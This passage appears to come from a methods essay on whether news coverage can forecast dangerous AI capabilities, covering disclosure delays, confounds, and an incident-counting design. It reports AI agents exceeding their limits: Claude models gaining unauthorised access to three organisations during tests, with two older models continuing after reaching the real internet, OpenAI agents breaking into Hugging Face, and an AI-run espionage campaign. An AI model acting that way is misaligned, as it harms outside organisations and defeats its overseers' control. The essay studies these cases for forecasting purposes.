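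The calculation also assumes that every month is equally likely to have an alarm. But alarms come in runs because a big story lasts for months, and announcements bunch together when rival companies reach similar levels. A test can allow for this by sliding the pattern of alarms along the calendar one month at a time, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and counting how often the shifted pattern does as well as the real one. However, 36 months allow only 36 positions. Even if the real pattern beat all the others, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 36, or 2.8%.

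Including lower thresholds or smaller companies' models would provide more events to test against, but an index that predicts these events might not predict the severe ones, just as success in predicting small outbreaks of violence might not carry over to severe outbreaks.

### When the news comes after the capability

An index can also fail, or seem to succeed, because a capability and its announcement have different dates. For example, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a new method for a famous logic problem on 16 October 2026, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation and posted the paper on the evening of 26 October, California time. The capability therefore existed for ten days before newspapers could report it.

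Claude Mythos Preview had a dangerous capability in the sense used here, unlike the faster logic algorithm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February and published the document on 7 April, 42 days later. This is only an approximate measure of the delay between the capability appearing and its disclosure, because the early version may have been weaker than the final one, or the capability may have appeared earlier, during training. Anthropic's most recent general risk report didn't cover Mythos Preview, and the strongest model it discussed was Claude Opus 4.6.

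News can take longer to appear when AI does harm. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and identified it as an espionage campaign run mostly by AI. The company published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in mid-November.

Sometimes even the company doesn't know about an incident when it happens. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The earliest incident was in April (Willison, 2026). OpenAI discovered sooner that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, but this still took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour, according to The Decoder.

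| Case | Earliest known date | Public date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might be Critical | 6 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 1 day |
| 3-SAT algorithm | 16 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 10 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| AI-run espionage campaign | mid-September 2025 | mid-November 2025 | about two months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | three to four months |

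Because the delay varies from a day to several months, a researcher can't correct for it by shifting the index back by a fixed amount. These cases also leave out any capability that a company hasn't disclosed, so they may make typical delays look shorter than they are.

The result of a test can depend on which date it treats as the model's arrival. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing a powerful new model, after descriptions of the model, Mythos, were found in a publicly accessible data store. An alarm triggered by the resulting coverage would have come 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, but 12 days before Anthropic published the system card. A test that used the publication date would count the alarm as a successful warning, although it preceded only the publication.

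A test of how close a capability is should use the earlier date. The researcher should still record both dates, because the forecasting equations must use only information that outsiders had at the time. If she entered Mythos Preview's results under February, the equation without the index would include information that newspapers could not have had, which would bias the comparison against the index.

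### Publicity without progress

Coverage of an AI company can rise for reasons unrelated to what its systems can do. In November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in the same week that one of its mathematicians announced the solution of a famous problem with Claude's help. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) carries a photograph of Anthropic executives at the stock exchange. Only the mathematics was evidence of what Claude could do. A count of articles mentioning Anthropic would combine coverage of both events, and an article about the share listing could easily count as danger coverage if it mentioned the company's risks.

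Lawsuits are another source of coverage. *Visible to the Court* (2026) finds that AI-related cases in US federal court opinions have more than doubled since 2023. Many concern past harms or business disputes, and a trial can bring an old incident back into the news. The paper also finds a small cluster of cases as early as 2006, all against one company accused of fraud involving "artificial intelligence software". One dispute can therefore produce a burst of AI cases without any advance in AI.

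Elections can raise the count, as candidates argue about AI and reporters write about faked videos, or lower it by crowding out other news. Product launches are harder to deal with because some bring new abilities. A shopping assistant and a model that can break into browsers may get equally large launch campaigns.

A researcher can add counts of launches, new lawsuits and election months to both forecasting equations to test whether the index still improves the forecast. With 12 quarters of data, she can add one or two of these variables at most. Controlling for launches may also remove some real information, since the public often learns what a stronger model can do when it launches.

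Publicity can even change the record of incidents used to check the index. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, which covered 141,006 test runs and uncovered the three incidents.

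A news index would have jumped after 21 July, nine days before Anthropic's disclosure. If the test dated incidents by their disclosure, the index would wrongly appear to have predicted three of them, when one disclosure had led to another and at least one of the incidents had happened in April. Dating incidents by when they happened removes this false success but not the whole problem. The April incident is on record only because someone went looking in July, and quiet periods may look safe because nobody has searched them.

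Coverage could also lead companies to disclose less, if they expect bad publicity. The record would then contain fewer incidents just when newspapers were most interested in them. The best protection is to rely on outside tests that run on a fixed schedule.

### A design that could survive

A better index would score only reports of test results and incidents, which would exclude most articles about AI danger. It would count commentary in a separate series, so a columnist's prediction would not affect the score, however many newspapers printed it.

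For each report, the researcher records which system was involved, what it did, who measured it, when it happened and when it became public. She then merges all reports of the same event into one entry. A test result counts only if it beats the best earlier result on the same test, so repeated coverage of the same score can't raise the index.

The summer of 2026 shows how this would work. On 26 August, OpenAI and two research firms published reports on the July break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic revisited its own three incidents and one that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August. In September, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic had found a fourth case.

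| Public date | Report | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | one new incident |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | three new incidents, dated to when they happened |
| 4 August | AI Security Institute reports an incident with Claude Mythos 5 | one new incident |
| 26 August | Three organisations publish reports on the July break-in | more detail on an existing entry |
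| 31 August | Anthropic discusses four known incidents | none |
| 10 September | Muncaster reports Anthropic's fourth case | one new incident, under its original date |

The total would be six incidents however many articles newspapers printed about these reports. That count still depends on the rule for what makes a separate incident. Anthropic's three incidents involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation, so someone else might have counted six incidents instead of three. The incidents also differed greatly in scale. In one, a model scanned about 9,000 targets, and in another, a malicious software package ended up on 15 real systems.

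A count of incidents also doesn't directly measure ability. Anthropic had eased the models' usual safeguards for these tests, and the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests. Two older models continued after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest one stopped. A more capable model can therefore cause fewer incidents, which is a good reason to keep test results and incidents in separate series.

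The index also needs error bands that cover mistakes in classifying articles and in merging reports, which the researcher can estimate from a sample checked by hand. With so few entries, chance matters even if nobody makes a mistake. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, a quarter with six of them is consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 2 to 13 a quarter (a 95% interval), so a fall from six to three could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is wider, because incidents from the same company or the same faulty test aren't independent, and no band can cover undisclosed incidents.

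Suppose this index passed the forecasting test: forecasts that used it had an average squared error 15% lower than forecasts from past scores alone, and were closer in 10 of 12 quarters. Its publisher could then say, for example, "Newspapers reported four new pieces of evidence about AI hacking this quarter, and over the past three years such reports have modestly improved forecasts of the next cyber scores." That statement would cover only public evidence and one set of tests. It would not give a date for the next dangerous capability or the probability of an attack. Passing the test for hacking would also not show that the index works for biological weapons, where there are far fewer results to forecast.
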